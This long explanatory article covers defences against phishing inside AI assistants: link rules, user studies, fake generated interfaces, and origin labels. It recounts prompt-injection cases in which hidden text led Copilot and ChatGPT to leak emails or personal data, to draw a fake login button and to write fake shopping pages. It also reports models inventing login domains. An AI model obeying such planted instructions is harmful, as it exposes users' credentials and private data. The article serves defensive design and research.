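Security training often teaches people to check a link before clicking. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) measured whether people do this. The researchers asked 115 university students and staff to handle an inbox for a fictional event, without telling them that four of the emails were phishing. Eye-tracking worked for 78 participants.

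Three of the phishing emails contained links that hid their real address, and they persuaded 30%, 70% and 82% of participants to enter the requested information. The most successful email displayed a legitimate-looking web address as its link text. Participants hovered over one of these links and looked at the real address only twice in the whole experiment, and both times they reported the email.

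Most people who clicked could still see the address in the browser, but Zhuo and colleagues found no evidence that looking at it there protected them. Some of the fake domains closely resembled real ones. The researchers also note that once the page is open, users divide their attention between the address and the page's content.

Participants who looked at the sender's details fell for fewer phishing emails. A chat reply has no sender address, so its reader lacks the only cue linked to better results in this study. Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem, since participants marked the hidden address 83 times when the researchers later gave them the phishing emails on paper and asked them to point out anything suspicious.

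### Plain text and visible domains

The strictest rule is to show every address as plain text. The user then sees the whole address and has to copy it into a browser, which gives them time to reconsider. But the rule also makes legitimate sources harder to open, and long addresses are hard to read. An email program may also turn the address back into a link if the user pastes the reply into a message.

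Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for office work, used to remove links from its replies. Microsoft announced that this would end between late March and late May 2025. According to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat gets SafeLinks protection and more*, the change covered links found in the material that Copilot had used for its answer, and let users explore a subject further. That material can include emails from outsiders, so the change restored some of the links that an attacker can most easily plant.

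Showing the domain beside each link has much smaller drawbacks. The renderer should take the domain from the link's address and display it in a style the model cannot produce in Markdown. Otherwise, the model could write a false domain next to the link. In the running example, the user would see an unfamiliar domain beside the words "secure your account".

This helps only a user who reads the domain and knows which one to expect. It also fails when a stranger's page is hosted on a well-known company's domain, as with shared chats on claude.ai.

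### Removing suspicious addresses

Google checks the links in Gemini's replies against Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous websites, and removes any that are on it. This rarely removes a useful link, because few legitimate sites are on the list. But as Checkmarx points out, Google has to know that an address is malicious before it can remove it, and an attacker can register a new domain for each campaign.

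A link check can also go out of date, because a site that looks harmless when the reply appears may be on a list of dangerous sites an hour later. When Microsoft restored links in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, it added a check at the time of the click, including for users without Safe Links, its separate link-checking service. A click-time check also covers old conversations that a user reopens, but it misses sites that nobody has reported.

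Checkmarx examined whether links could leak data from Gemini and from Copilot Chat in a development environment. The links carried private text in their addresses, as in the Slack AI attack. Checkmarx reported this to Google on October 5, 2025, and Google closed the report four days later, saying a fix was not feasible. Gemini kept its existing image and link defences, which do not stop a link to a new domain.

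Checkmarx's published demonstration for Copilot Chat was the image request described earlier. Microsoft closed that report on November 4 without a fix, but passed the findings to its engineers so they could look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users. Checkmarx inferred that Microsoft would not fix the link version either.

The car-search example supports Google's answer up to a point. A product that blocked every link containing information from the conversation would block many useful ones. But a product could ask the user before opening such links, as OpenAI does.

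### Asking before a link opens

A product can show a confirmation page with the full address whenever a user clicks a link. This works even for addresses that no security company has seen before, and it lets phone users see the address without long-pressing the link. But most links are harmless, so people soon learn to press "continue" without reading.

OpenAI tries to limit how often users must confirm links by applying the same public-address rule it uses for images. If its crawler has not recorded an address, the user may see a dialog headed "Check this link is safe", with the address and a warning that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page, users must confirm every link to websites that have opted out of being catalogued by the company.

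OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a further step. When the software detects that information learned in the conversation would be sent to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. A dialog that shows "your home address" is much easier to act on than one that shows a long string of characters. The same check covers pages that the agent opens in Deep Research and in Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

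Rehberger, on Embrace The Red, calls the public-address rule a significant improvement but not a complete solution. He also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the rule and may leave it out of a new feature.

The rule protects against leaks much better than against deception, because a phishing page can use the same address for every victim, and a crawler can find it like any other page. OpenAI says the rule does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site will not try to manipulate the user. Developers who adopt the rule should not present the absence of a warning as a sign that a site is safe.

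### Wrong login addresses that nobody planted

A model can also send users to the wrong site through its own error. In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The questions were ordinary ones, such as a request for the login page from someone who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains:

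| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or the site was parked or inactive | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

Netcraft's test shows that these models invented login addresses for real companies, but not how often a user would have received one. Netcraft counted distinct domains rather than answers, so if a model gave a bank's correct address 99 times and an invented one once, the count would be one right domain and one wrong one. The figures therefore do not support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could be sent to a site the brand does not own.

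Netcraft also found a live case in which Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered a question about the login page of the bank Wells Fargo by placing a fake page hosted on Google Sites above the real one. Showing the domain would have helped little, since it belonged to Google. In Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025), Netcraft's Robert Duncan notes that major brands spent decades getting their sites to the top of search results. That work does not automatically carry over to an assistant's answers.

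A much larger test followed on June 30, 2026. *Phantom Squatting*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 913 brands and 685,339 prompts. Two small models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 13,229 (about 0.6%) were already known to be malicious and about 37% led to no website.

Unlike Netcraft, Unit 42 designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so its rates are weak evidence of how models answer ordinary questions. Both models dated from the first half of 2025, and one produced dead addresses more often than the other (44.6% against 27.5%). Most of the dead addresses were invented pages or subdomains of real domains, which an outsider cannot register.

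Unit 42 counts about 250,000 domains that an attacker could still register, but its own breakdown lists only about 87,600 dead addresses with an unregistered domain. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Attackers would have plenty of choice even with the smaller number.

The researchers monitored the invented domains and saw attackers register some of them 18 to 51 days later. One hosted a phishing kit, a ready-made set of fake pages. The attackers may have thought of the names themselves rather than getting them from a model, since a criminal can also guess what sounds right for a company's login page, but a user who follows the model's link reaches the same page either way.

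Developers can reduce these errors by making an address clickable only if it appeared in a search result or a page that the assistant read. This removes addresses the model made up, but not planted ones. OpenAI's public-address rule would also catch an invented domain until someone put a page there and the crawler recorded it. For the platform's own account pages, the assistant can direct the user to the account menu instead of writing a link.

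### A small task before the link opens

If people click through confirmation pages, a product could instead give them a task that requires reading the address. Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *URL Inspection Tasks* with 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan. Participants played an employee with 15 minutes to handle 14 emails, three of which were phishing. They had to open the links in honest emails and report suspicious emails.

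The main study had 1,573 American participants in four groups. One group got no help. Another saw a confirmation page with the address after each click. A third had to drag the pieces of the address into place, a task that nobody could get wrong. The fourth had to pick the domain from a list, highlight it in the address, or retype it.

The software compared what the user typed with the link's real domain. Someone who thought a link led to PayPal would often type PayPal's address, and the software would then show that the link went elsewhere and ask whether to continue.

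| Help after the click | Phishing links opened | Honest links opened | Typical time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74.5% | 90.6% | None |
| Confirmation page | 57.2% | 87.9% | 3 seconds |
| Dragging the pieces into place | 61.0% | 89.4% | 6–7 seconds |
| Picking, highlighting or retyping the domain | 35.0% | 82.1% | 7–10 seconds |

Extra effort alone did not help. Dragging the pieces took about twice as long as reading the confirmation page but worked no better. The tasks that helped were those that could reveal when a link led somewhere the user did not expect.

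Retyping worked best against misspelled domains, because people tend to type the correct spelling without noticing the error. With retyping, participants opened 17.1% of those links, compared with 79.2% without help. They still opened 42.9% of links when the fake domain added a word to the end of the brand's name. A user can copy such a domain correctly without knowing that it belongs to someone else.

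The tasks also deterred some people from following legitimate links, although Lain and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant. In the main study, participants saw the list of domains only on phishing links, so the study did not measure how that task affects the use of legitimate ones.

In a longer follow-up with 500 Americans, every group did worse, but the tasks still worked best. Participants opened 48.8% of phishing links with the tasks, 69.1% with the confirmation page and 83.3% without help. The tasks cut the rate from 53.2% to 25.9% in Germany, but only from 82.2% to 57.1% in Japan, where the confirmation page did almost as well at 60.7%. The researchers suspect that familiarity with the Latin alphabet matters, though the Japanese participants were also older.

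Phishing made up more than a fifth of the emails in the main study, far more than the share of dangerous links in most assistants' replies. If one link in 1,000 were dangerous (a number invented for illustration) and the study's rates held, replacing a confirmation page with a task would prevent about two more visits to dangerous sites over 10,000 clicks. It would also take up 11 to 19 hours of users' time in total and lead them to abandon about 580 additional safe links.

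Lain and colleagues recommend using the tasks only occasionally, where high security is needed. In an assistant, that could mean replies that combine an account warning with a link to an outside site. The researchers tested the tasks on email in a browser and left phones to later work, since highlighting and typing an address would be more awkward there.

### The false account warning under each rule

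In the running example, the link in the false account warning leads to a new phishing page. The table shows what each rule does to that link and to a link that carries private data.

| Rule | Link in the false account warning | Link carrying private data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | Works if the user copies the address | Leaks if the user copies the address |
| Domain always visible | Works unless the user notices the domain | Leaks unless the user notices the domain |
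| Removal of known malicious addresses | Works until someone reports the site | Leaks until someone reports the site |
| Confirmation page | Works if the user continues | Leaks if the user continues |
| Only public addresses open unasked | Works without a warning if the crawler has recorded the page | Usually triggers a warning |
| Task before opening | Works if the user passes the task or ignores the mismatch | Leaks in the same cases |

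Every rule can let the false warning's link through, and most of the rules depend on the user's judgement. The product can improve that judgement because it can determine with certainty whether the link leads to one of its own sites. A confirmation page could state that the link leaves the assistant's site and that the company never handles account security on outside sites. Participants in Lain's study had to know the right domain themselves, but here the product could supply it. This wording still needs to be tested with users.

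Some user requests can also justify a stricter rule. Someone who asks for a summary of a page already has that page open, so the summary rarely needs live links. The product could show every address in such a summary as plain text, and keep working links for web searches, where people expect to visit the sources. In the running example, this would remove the one-click route without making the summary much less useful. However, the user would still read that an unfamiliar device had signed in, and could still copy the address or call a phone number given in its place.

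## Generated buttons, forms and pages

In the running example, the password form is on an outside page, so the attacker needs the user to leave the assistant. If the product also displays generated interfaces, the model can put a password box directly under the false warning. The user then never sees another site's address, and rules about links don't apply because there is no link.

A button is also harder to check than a link. The renderer can print a link's address beside it, but a button triggers a hidden action, such as submitting a form or deleting an account, and its label can describe something else.

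### A login button made from a diagram

Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw flowcharts from Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams. In October 2025, the researcher Adam Logue described how planted instructions made Copilot draw a login button. The instructions were in white text in an Excel spreadsheet that the user asked Copilot to summarise, according to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Copilot looked up the user's recent emails and put their contents in the address of a link inside the diagram.

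Red Hot Cyber reports that the diagram was styled as a button with a padlock emoji and suggested that the user had to log in to see the document's sensitive contents. Clicking it sent the emails to Logue's server. According to CyberMaterial (2025), a mock Microsoft 365 login screen then appeared, which made the request seem genuine.

Mermaid lets an author style a box and attach a link to it. Both features are useful in an ordinary flowchart, but together they were enough to make a fake login button, which Mermaid itself doesn't provide. Logue noted a similar flaw in the programming tool Cursor, whose diagrams could load outside images and so leak data without a click. Developers who add a library for diagrams, maps or formulas therefore need to check everything it can style, link to or load.

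Logue reported the flaw on August 15, 2025, and Microsoft resolved it on September 26. According to daily.dev's summary of Logue's account, the fix stopped users from interacting with content in diagrams. Few people need clickable flowcharts, so users lose little. A diagram can still look like a login button, but clicking it does nothing, whatever instructions the model has followed.

### A shopping page to match the request

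*The AI Is the Phisher*, a report by the security company Radware, describes attacks in which Copilot and ChatGPT wrote whole web pages. The researchers planted instructions in a shared document or an email that the assistant would read. When a user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon, the assistant wrote a page resembling Amazon's shop and checkout and told the user the answer was ready.

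The page asked for an email address, a password, a delivery address and credit card details. The researchers had chosen those fields in advance, but the model tailored the rest of the page to the user's request. The researchers said a banking question could have produced a page that looked like a bank's.

The page was an HTML file and did not appear in the chat. The user had to download the file, open it, fill in the form and submit it, which gave a cautious person several chances to stop. But a file opened from disk has no domain to check, and the content security policy of the assistant's site does not cover it.

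In another version of the attack, the user did not have to type anything. The assistant put personal details it already had into the file, and opening the file sent them to the researchers. The details included a home address and the times when the user usually visited a café and came home.

Radware reported the attacks to Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI did not accept that the report described a flaw, but in later tests Radware could not reproduce the attacks on either service. The researchers argue that people are more likely to trust a page they have just asked for. This is plausible, but they did not test it on users, and they give no success rate.

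Radware recommends controls on downloadable HTML files. For example, a product could display generated pages only within its own interface, in a frame that cannot contact outside servers. Users who want a copy could download the code as a text file, which does not run when they open it.

### A preview that the model could open

Rehberger's leak through Copilot's HTML preview, which sent private data to an outside server in a font's address, worked only while the preview was open. Copilot normally showed the page's code first, so the user had to click to switch views before the browser would load anything. But Rehberger reports on Embrace The Red that planted text could also reliably make Copilot open the preview itself, so the attack no longer needed a click.

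The default view gave no protection because the model could change it. If a product relies on a click as a safeguard, its own code has to receive that click from the user, and the model must have no other way to get the same result.

Rehberger also combined the preview with Copilot's memory, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. A planted memory could make Copilot open a preview that leaked data whenever the user mentioned a password, even in a new chat with no suspicious document. Microsoft reported a fix for that combination in December 2025, about three months before it fixed the preview itself.

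### Free HTML in a sandboxed frame

The most flexible way to display a generated interface is to let the model write the HTML and run it in a frame (a page embedded in the main page). The model controls everything in the frame, including colours, fonts and logos, and the product's code draws only what is outside it. The frame has no trustworthy name on it unless the product adds one. Even if developers tell the model not to imitate the platform, an attacker can plant text that instructs it to do so.

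A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the browser puts on a frame. It can keep a program in the frame from reading the user's session or redrawing the account menu. A2UI, an open-source project for generated interfaces, warns against giving a frame both permission to run programs and permission to count as part of the site it came from. With both permissions, a program in a frame from the product's own site can remove the sandbox. A2UI therefore puts outside apps in a frame within a frame and never gives the inner one the same-site permission.

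Hosting the frame on a separate domain gives further protection if a developer gets these settings wrong. It should also stop password managers from offering the user's password for the assistant in a form inside the frame, because they normally offer a saved password only on the site where the user saved it.

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but even a tightly restricted frame can show an exact copy of the platform's sign-in dialog, and the user can type a password into it. Whether the password leaves the frame depends on where the frame may send data. A content security policy needs a separate entry to restrict where forms can be submitted, because the default for other content does not cover them. The page around the frame should also limit which addresses the frame can navigate to, since data can be sent as part of an address, just as it can in an image's address.

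### A fixed catalogue of components

A2UI, short for Agent-to-User Interface, avoids running code that the model wrote. The product's developers choose a catalogue of components, such as cards, buttons and text fields, and the agent can request only these. The agent sends a description of the interface, and the renderer builds it from the product's own versions of the components.

Under A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), the agent first sends a message that creates a surface, the area where the interface will appear. It then lists the components and how they fit together, and supplies the data to show in them, such as a customer's name. When the user presses a button, the renderer sends the name of the button's action back to the agent. The product validates everything the agent sends against the catalogue's schema, a formal statement of which fields each component may have and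 what type of value goes in each.

The specification also covers functions, which are tasks that the product's own code carries out. The function that opens a web address runs only after the user clicks or taps something, and the agent cannot call it directly. Copilot's preview had no such rule.

The product controls the styling. Version 1.0 of A2UI removed the fields for brand colours, and a message that tries to set a theme when it creates a surface is invalid. Google's *Introducing A2UI* presents this control as an advantage because the agent's output "always feels native to your app". It is also a weakness, because a false account warning generated by the agent would have the product's own typeface, spacing and buttons without any effort from the attacker.

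In version 1.0, the message that creates a surface has no field for the agent's name or icon, so the product has to add the name from its own record of which agent sent the message. If agents supplied their own names, they could choose misleading ones, as the publisher of a shared chat can.

How closely an agent can imitate the platform depends on which components are in the catalogue. If the catalogue includes a security alert, the agent can issue one, so developers should leave out every component that the platform's own controls use for warnings, permissions and sign-in. A2UI also lets developers add a component that contains a frame of ordinary HTML, where the catalogue's limits do not apply.

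### Third-party apps in the chat

ChatGPT and Claude also display small apps from other companies, such as a map or a booking form. Both support MCP Apps, an extension of the Model Context Protocol, which is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. OpenAI's kit for building ChatGPT apps is the Apps SDK.

An outside company writes the app's HTML, and the model decides when to use the app and passes it details such as a city or a date. Under the proposal for the extension (Model Context Protocol, 2025), app makers would declare their templates beforehand so that the host, the assistant that displays the app, could review the HTML before showing it. Messages between the app and the host have a fixed structure, so they can be audited.

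The host must run each app in a sandboxed frame on a separate origin, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026*. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* tells developers to declare every outside server their app contacts, and Anthropic states that Claude blocks any others by default.

A review of the template covers its layout and fixed text, but not the data the app loads later. An app could pass review with an empty message box and then fill it with an account warning.

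Three sets of design rules cover how these apps look: OpenAI's *UI guidelines*, Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, and the Model Context Protocol's *Design Guidelines*, which appeared in a preview of the project's documentation in March 2026.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the app's name appear? | ChatGPT always adds the app's name and logo itself | Claude can show the app's own icon in a title bar if the tool's title and any custom connector's name leave out "Claude" and "Anthropic" | The host typically draws a title bar with the app's name and shows which server or connector supplied it |
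| What may the app style? | Brand colours on accents and main buttons, with system fonts, text colours and backgrounds | Brand colours on accents, with Claude's colours for text, backgrounds, borders and icons | Brand colours in content such as charts, with the host's colours for text, backgrounds and borders |
| What may it not imitate? | ChatGPT's features, in a card | Claude's chat input and other conversational features | Chat bubbles, the text input, the send button, system notifications and permission dialogs |

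Only the Model Context Protocol's guidelines specifically mention imitations of system notifications and permission dialogs. They add that most hosts prohibit these imitations in their app submission rules.

The styling rules work against the rules on imitation. An app may not copy the host's features, but it has to use the host's colours and often its fonts. OpenAI also supplies ready-made buttons and input fields that match ChatGPT. A card built from those parts could display a notice that the user's session has expired and still follow every styling rule, so a reviewer would have to reject it for its wording.

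On the web, Claude displays an app within the conversation without a border unless the app's developer sets one. If the app has no border and its colours match the conversation's, a user may not notice where the model's reply ends and another company's content begins. The platform could draw a border that developers can't remove.

In full screen, the app fills most of the window. ChatGPT and Claude keep the chat input visible on top of it, and Claude puts the close button in its own header bar. Users can tell from these controls that they are still in the assistant, but the controls could also make a false notice in the app look more like the assistant's own. The app's name therefore needs to stay visible in full screen too.

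### Valid descriptions that deceive

A schema can require every button to have a label and an action, but it cannot ensure that the label describes the action. In one example from *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026), an "Approve" button deletes the user's account. In another, an attacker has added fields for "corporate email verification" and a password to a booking assistant's payment form. Every field has the right format, so the renderer draws what looks like a normal checkout page.

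Uddin and Hajira found no public collection of such descriptions, so they wrote software to generate one. It produced 3,000 honest interfaces for bookings, shopping, data dashboards, forms and approvals. It then made 1,000 malicious ones by altering honest ones in one of five ways:

- adding fields for passwords or payment details
- connecting a display to private data
- giving a harmful action a harmless label
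- letting an approval run before the required checks
- burying the page in extra layers and filler components

The software reduced each description to 18 numbers, such as its count of components, the depth of its layers and how often words like "password" appeared. The researchers trained three standard detectors on 80% of the collection and tested them on the remaining 800 descriptions, of which 200 were malicious. The table shows the results. The last figure for Isolation Forest was calculated from the precision that the paper reports.

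| Detector | Training data | Malicious descriptions caught | Honest descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random Forest | Honest and malicious examples, with labels | 148 of 200 | 3 of 600 |
| Autoencoder | Honest examples only | 147 of 200 | 39 of 600 |
| Isolation Forest | Both kinds, without labels | 87 of 200 | 28 of 600 |

Random Forest made the fewest mistakes, but a new product has no labelled attacks to train it on. Uddin and Hajira therefore consider the autoencoder more practical at first, as long as it logs suspicious interfaces rather than blocking them.

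Random Forest caught every page with extra layers and did well on added password fields, but it often missed mislabelled buttons. One of the 18 numbers, the share of components that are mismatched buttons, is meant to detect them. One bad button among 20 components gives a score of only 0.05, and an attacker can lower the score further by adding harmless components. Uddin and Hajira plan to examine components individually, which would avoid this dilution.

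The good result for password fields may not hold outside the experiment. The attack software added words such as "password" and "credit card", and the detector looked for the same words. An attacker can use other words, and the researchers did not test attackers who try to avoid detection.

The detector also relied heavily on a page's size and shape. Random Forest reached an F1 score of 0.772 with the structural numbers alone and 0.843 with all 18. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A false account warning with one text box and one button would have an ordinary shape.

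A quarter of the test descriptions were malicious. If the real share were one in 10,000, the hypothetical rate used earlier for false notices, only about 1.5% of Random Forest's alarms would be correct, assuming it performed as it did in the test. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on three false alarms in a single split of artificial data.

### Rules a reviewer can check

A product that builds interfaces from component descriptions can block certain fields and actions without detecting whether a description is malicious. The most useful rule is never to show a field for a password, one-time code, recovery code or card number in the reply area. The company can then tell users that any request for these in a reply is fake.

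Users should sign in only through the platform's own controls. When an app needs the user to sign in, it can notify the platform, whose own code then displays a prompt naming the app. The platform must also control where the prompt leads. In the CoPhish attack, Microsoft supplied the "Login" button, but the agent's builder chose its destination. Payments can work the same way, although legitimate apps lose some control over their checkout and their users may need an extra step.

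Software can easily recognise a password component, but an agent can also ask for a password in an ordinary text field with an unusual label. Anthropic already advises app makers to leave free text to the chat input. A component catalogue limited to choices, dates and sliders would go further, because generated cards would have no field for a password, though the agent could still ask the user to type it into the chat.

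If the model can write any HTML, the product cannot enforce a ban on password fields, because the model can draw something that looks like a text box and record what the user types. The product then has to stop text typed in the frame from leaving it without the user's approval, even in messages to the model, which might pass the text on through another tool.

A developer can check these rules with harmless prepared interfaces and a test account:

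| Rule | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The reply area has no credential fields | Give the renderer a form with a password component, then one with a text field labelled "Password". It should refuse both |
| Only the platform controls ask for sign-in | Connect a test app that needs an account, and find out whose code draws the prompt and sets its destination |
| The platform describes a serious action before it happens | Label a button "View invoice" and have it delete a test record. The platform's confirmation should mention the deletion |
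| Generated forms send data only to approved servers | Submit a made-up word to an unlisted test server, whose log should stay empty |
| The model cannot open a preview | Ask the assistant to open one. It should wait for the user's click |
| Diagrams have no links or outside images | Render a diagram that contains both, and check the page and the browser's network log |
| The app's name and border stay visible | Open a test app in the chat, in a side panel, in full screen and on a phone, and try to cover or remove them |
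| Generated pages do not run outside the product's frame | Ask for a web page and check whether the product offers it as an HTML file |
| Password managers do not fill in generated forms | Save a test password for the platform, then see whether the manager offers it in a generated form |

An outside reviewer has to ask the assistant for these interfaces, so if the model refuses to write a password form, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the renderer would display one. The developer should repeat the checks after adding any component or display library, even one that, like Mermaid, seems unrelated to sign-in.

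## Showing the user who is speaking

Blocking images, limiting links and refusing to draw password fields don't remove the text of the false warning, so the user needs to know whether it came from the platform or the model. An origin label is a mark that the platform, not the model, adds to displayed content to show where it came from. The names that ChatGPT and Claude add to third-party apps are a loose example.

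### What the label has to do

A label that protects users from false notices has to meet four conditions:

- The platform's code draws it, using the product's own record of where the content came from.
- It sits where the model cannot write.
- Nothing in the reply area can reproduce it.
- Users notice when it is missing.

Ordinary code can draw and position the label, but preventing the model from copying it is harder. A Markdown reply can't set colours or draw outside its own column, so it can't produce a coloured band that runs from the conversation into the menu beside it. But the model can still write the label's words, and if the product displays images or generated pages, the model can supply a picture of the band and the menu.

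The last condition is the hardest because it depends on the user. Suppose the platform puts a blue shield on every genuine account notice. An attacker doesn't need to copy the shield, because a false warning can appear without one. With nothing on the screen to prompt them, the user then has to remember that genuine warnings carry a shield, see that this one doesn't, and conclude that it is false, all while worrying that a stranger is in the account.

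The platform could instead label the model's text "Written by AI", but the label would appear on every reply, and people who have seen it beside hundreds of harmless answers have little reason to read it again when it appears on a false warning. Some people may also think the assistant speaks for the company, in which case the label would not change how they respond to the warning.

Browser makers have faced this choice since the 1990s, and researchers have measured how people respond to the marks they tried.

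### A missing picture at a bank

In the mid-2000s, several American banks asked customers to choose a picture, which the bank showed above the password box at every login. People running a phishing site would not know which picture to show, so the banks told customers to check for their picture before typing a password.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one such bank to complete tasks on its website. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and the others played a role with a test account. Software on the laptop made the login page look less and less safe. It first removed the signs of an encrypted connection, and all 63 people whose behaviour the researchers could confirm still typed the password.

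Next, the software replaced the picture with a short maintenance notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. Of 60 people, 58 typed the password, including 23 of the 25 using their own accounts. Finally, a full-page browser warning stopped 27 of 57 people, including 14 of the 22 using their own accounts.

The warning page did far better than the missing picture, but everyone saw the clues in the same order, so some of its effect may have come from suspicion built up by earlier clues. Most participants were students. Three people refused to take part for privacy reasons and might have been more careful, though they are too few to change the result much.

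The maintenance notice was itself false, a few lines of plain text that gave an excuse for the missing mark. It worked even though "maintenance" was misspelled. A model could write a similar excuse for any missing origin label, so developers who test a label should include a false notice that excuses its absence.

*Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored* (2007), a blog post about the study, attributes users' neglect of these indicators to inconsistent design. PayPal had several login pages, all different, so a customer who saw no picture would probably assume that this page didn't use one. An assistant's users could excuse a missing indicator in the same way if its genuine notices look different on the web, on a phone and in an email sidebar.

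The picture could also do harm when it was present. An attacker who relays pages between the customer and the bank can fetch the right picture and display it, yet some of the companies told customers that seeing it meant they could safely enter their password. One participant said he had ignored the browser's full-page warning because the right picture then appeared.

### Copies of the browser inside a page

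An attacker can also imitate the mark. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 people 20 websites and asked which were fake. One fake PayPal site displayed its own imitation address bar, status bar and lock icon. It fooled 81% of participants, whose average confidence in the wrong answer was 4.5 out of 5.

Five of the 22 participants never looked at the browser's own controls, and they had the five lowest scores. Others looked but didn't know which parts of the window a website could draw. Some trusted a lock icon in the page more than one in the browser's frame. At the time, Firefox turned the address bar yellow on encrypted pages, and one regular Firefox user had assumed the colour was part of the website's design.

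Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, built a more elaborate copy, a working browser window inside a web page. People could drag it within the page, and clicking its lock showed false certificate details. Of the 27 participants, 63% took it for a real window showing the real site.

The rate was 63% whether or not the false window's colours matched those of the computer's own windows. Nobody had told participants to watch the colours, and the researchers thought training might help. Only three people rejected all the false windows. Two had tried a feature the copy lacked, such as the right-click menu, and the other distrusted every pop-up.

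Jackson and colleagues also tested Internet Explorer 7's new green address bar, which marked sites whose owners had proved their legal identity. People who saw the green bar without an explanation did no better than people who never saw it. Those who had read the browser's help file accepted more of the false windows than the group with no green bar. The help file also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers concluded that every phishing page would trigger one, so they took the lack of a warning as approval.

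Both studies were small, and both told participants to look for fakes, which should make people more careful than they are at home. Browsers have changed a good deal since, but people still had trouble spotting fakes after those changes. *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015), an eye-tracking study, found that participants detected only 53% of phishing sites even when they knew to look for them.

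### Company names in the address bar

The largest test of a missing mark took place in Chrome, which then displayed a company's legal name beside the address if the site had an extended validation certificate. An outside authority issues these certificates after checking who owns the business. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid the name from 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of copies of the browser.

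| Behaviour on sites with a verified name | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forms submitted per 100 page loads | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| Downloads started per 100 page loads | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Site information panel opened, per 100 page loads | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. People occasionally clicked on the name, perhaps by accident, but they were not noticeably more cautious with forms or payment cards when it was missing. Among the 20 most-visited sites with verified names, only one had a statistically significant drop in visits after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

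The experiment resembles an attack in which everything looks right except for the missing mark, but the users were on the real sites, so they were right to carry on. Thompson and colleagues accept that a missing name might still lead someone to look harder at an obviously wrong address.

In one survey, researchers showed 1,180 Americans a Google sign-in page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com, a link-shortening service. Asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google and 13% relied on the address. The researchers tried seven designs for the address bar, including one that displayed only "tinyurl.com", and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about signing in. If developers print the domain beside every link in a reply, making it more prominent may likewise not lead many more users to check it.

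A verified name can also be accurate but misleading. One researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". Another registered a company called "Stripe, Inc.", the same name as a well-known payments company, in a different American state. A platform that labels custom agents with their builders' registered names would have the same problem.

Thompson and colleagues recommend relying less on subtle signs that a site's identity is good and more on active warnings, such as a full-page message when a domain looks suspiciously like a popular one. Dhamija and colleagues made a similar argument in 2006, writing that software must alert people to the untrusted state as well as mark the trusted one.

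### Why Chrome gave up the lock

The browser's lock icon met the technical conditions for a good label, because the browser drew it, a web page could not change it, and it appeared only when the connection was encrypted. But many people took it to mean that the website was honest. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research understood exactly what it meant. Google had already redesigned the icon in 2016 to try to correct this misunderstanding.

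The mistake was dangerous because nearly all phishing sites also used encryption and so displayed the lock. The lock was also no longer very informative, since by 2023 more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows were encrypted. Google announced that Chrome 117, due that September, would replace the lock with a neutral settings icon and keep the warning on unencrypted connections.

A shield or a tick on an assistant's genuine notices could lead users to the same misreading, because such symbols suggest that a message is true or an action is safe. Plain words such as "Account notice from the platform" imply less and are harder to misread.

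Chrome's approach of leaving the ordinary case unmarked and warning about the dangerous one is harder to apply to AI assistants. Chrome can detect with certainty whether a connection is encrypted, but an assistant cannot do the same for false notices in a reply, so its warnings will sometimes be missing when the user needs them.

### Personal marks in virtual reality

In a virtual-reality headset, a website can draw everything the wearer sees, and there is no toolbar above the page. In *Look Before You Leap*, Hosfelt, Outlaw and colleagues (2021) tested three ways for a browser to show that a message came from it and not from the website. Nine participants imagined following a link to buy tokens for a game, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to continue with different marks on display.

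Two of the marks were secret images that the browser showed only to the user. The Agent was a randomly assigned figure that users could customise, and the Sigil was a random symbol that they couldn't. Either would appear whenever the browser asked the user for a decision. Someone imitating the browser on a website could not know what a particular user's mark looked like, so they would have to guess, or show a loading symbol and hope that the user didn't wait for the mark to appear.

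| What the participant saw | Agent, average rating | Sigil, average rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| The real mark | 3.67 | 4.13 |
| The right shape in the wrong colour | 2.78 | 2.44 |
| A completely different mark | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| A loading symbol | 1.22 | 1.33 |

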